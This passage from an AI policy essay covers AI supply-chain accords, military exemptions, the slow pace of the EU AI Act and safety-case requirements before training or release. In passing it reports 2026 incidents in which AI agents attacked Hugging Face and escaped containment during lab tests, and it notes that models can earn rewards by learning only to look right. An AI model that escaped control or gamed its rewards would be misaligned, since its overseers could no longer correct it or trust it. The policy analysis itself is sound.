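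That month the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration covers security of supply, not the safety of models, but its members could use the same cooperation to find out who owns large clusters. They would need that information to enforce a later safety agreement. For cases like the Chilean one, a simpler measure would do more good. Countries could agree to require server companies to keep records of agents' activity for, say, a year and hand them over quickly when a foreign court asks.

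### When the state is both rule-maker and user

Governments write the rules for AI and also want to use it for war and espionage, so they tend to exempt themselves. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention has similar gaps. Governments have some reason for these exemptions, since an army cannot publish the weaknesses of its weapons and a civilian regulator may have nobody with the clearance to inspect them. But a model that escapes from a military data centre is at least as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

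Agreements between governments have the same conflict of interest. Rediff reported that a Chinese state news agency described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI more loosely than Bessent did, quoting Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Outside observers could hardly check compliance, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target.

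Secret military sites also weaken limits on civilian AI. Barnett thinks states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and may stockpile chips there before an agreement begins. A rival would have to assume that the chips were training a forbidden model. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. If governments refuse such inspections for AI, a rival could still get some idea of how many chips a site contains from satellite images, power lines and sales records.

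Within one country, a legislature can narrow the exemption by exempting particular uses rather than the underlying model. A developer that trains a general model and later sells versions to a bank and an air force would then have to test and secure the original under the usual rules. For models built only for the military, the legislature could require inspectors with security clearance to run the same tests and report to a committee that meets in private. The public would have to trust the committee's account of the results, but the people who wanted the weapon would no longer be the only ones judging whether it was safe.

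### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it fell more than 300-fold between the Act's proposal and the date the Commission could impose those fines.

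The rules for high-risk systems will take longer still. The EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though special provisions apply to public authorities. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems.

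Speed alone is a poor aim, because a rule written in four weeks may contain mistakes that last for years. Legislators can save time at less risk by deciding in advance who may act in an emergency, on what evidence and for how long. An official who can suspend a model for 30 days, subject to court review, can act before parliament understands a new danger. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce roughly this kind of power.

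The order in which governments act matters too. Barnett ranks the ways they could lose their ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to undo. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but he considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. He argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to start with cheap preparations such as tracking chips and requiring reports on capabilities. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions also supports starting with a chip register, because governments could easily abolish it if the danger turned out to be small but could not create one quickly after the chips had scattered.

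### Which aims are feasible

Legislators' aims differ greatly in what they require.

| What the aim requires | Aims |
|---|---|
| A legislature with authority over the developer | Make developers test and secure their models, keep records and report incidents; withdraw a model that runs on the developer's servers; compensate victims |
| Verification and agreement among the leading states | Cap the size of training runs worldwide; slow down for years without being overtaken; keep dangerous open-weight models from appearing anywhere; restrain military AI |
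| Knowledge that nobody yet has | Make an AI system want what its makers intend |

The aims in the top row are modest, but meeting them would have helped in 2026. Before the tests began, developers could have checked where their agents could go, and the owner of the German website could have learned of the hijacking weeks earlier. The aims in the middle row depend on inspections that no major power has yet accepted for AI.

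No statute can achieve the last aim, because laws work by giving people reasons to act, and people do not know how to do what this law would require. Engineers reward behaviour that looks right, but a model can earn the same rewards by learning only to look right. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". The UN's panel also found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, though some developers are more hopeful about their methods. A parliament can fund research on the problem and punish a company that ignores it, but it cannot order a solution by a certain date.

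### Proof of safety before training or release

Even if a legislature cannot make an AI system safe, it can forbid people to build or release the system until they have shown that it is safe. Other industries work this way. Since the 1990s, companies that operate oil platforms in British waters have had to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough for its use. Britain introduced the requirement after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to persuade the regulator that it has found the dangers and controlled them, so the regulator does not have to prove that the platform is dangerous.

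For a frontier model, the law could require such a case before training, before internal use and before release. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer would have to predict the model's capabilities from those of smaller models, describe how it would protect the parameters, and name the results that would make it stop training. Later cases could draw on tests of the model itself.

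The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which is convincing for a weak model but less so as capabilities grow. It could instead argue that safeguards would contain the model whatever it tried to do. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all failed to contain agents during tests. A third argument is that the model would never try to cause a catastrophe, but the developer would need to know what the model would do in situations nobody has tested, and that knowledge is missing.

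The law would also have to say how much proof is enough. Demanding certainty would rule out every technology, including aircraft. Suppose the legislature accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster for each long task. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, testers would have to run about three million such tasks without a disaster, in a setting where a disaster would do no harm. Engineers who certify aircraft can instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. Nobody can yet do that for a neural network, so a regulator would have to rely much more on expert judgement.

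If no developer can provide proof of safety, the result depends on the law's default. A statute that forbids training above some threshold without an approved safety case would halt all training above it, even if legislators had never voted for a halt. Existing models could stay in use, and developers could keep working on smaller ones. But politicians who say that nobody can stop AI development and also demand proof of safety before training should be prepared to stop it if developers cannot provide that proof.

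Unlike a ban with a fixed term, such a halt ends when somebody produces the evidence, so companies have a financial reason to pay for safety research. But competition would again be a problem, because the pressure to accept a weak case would grow each month unless the other leading states imposed a similar requirement and each could verify that the others applied it.

A regulator under that pressure might approve cases that merely look thorough. Granting an intermediate permission would be more honest. A developer that could not show that its model was safe to release might still be able to show that a few researchers could safely study it on an isolated network. The regulator could then widen access only as evidence of safety accumulated. Requirements that applied only to release would be easier to enforce, but they would let companies use the most capable systems internally without proof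 that this was safe.
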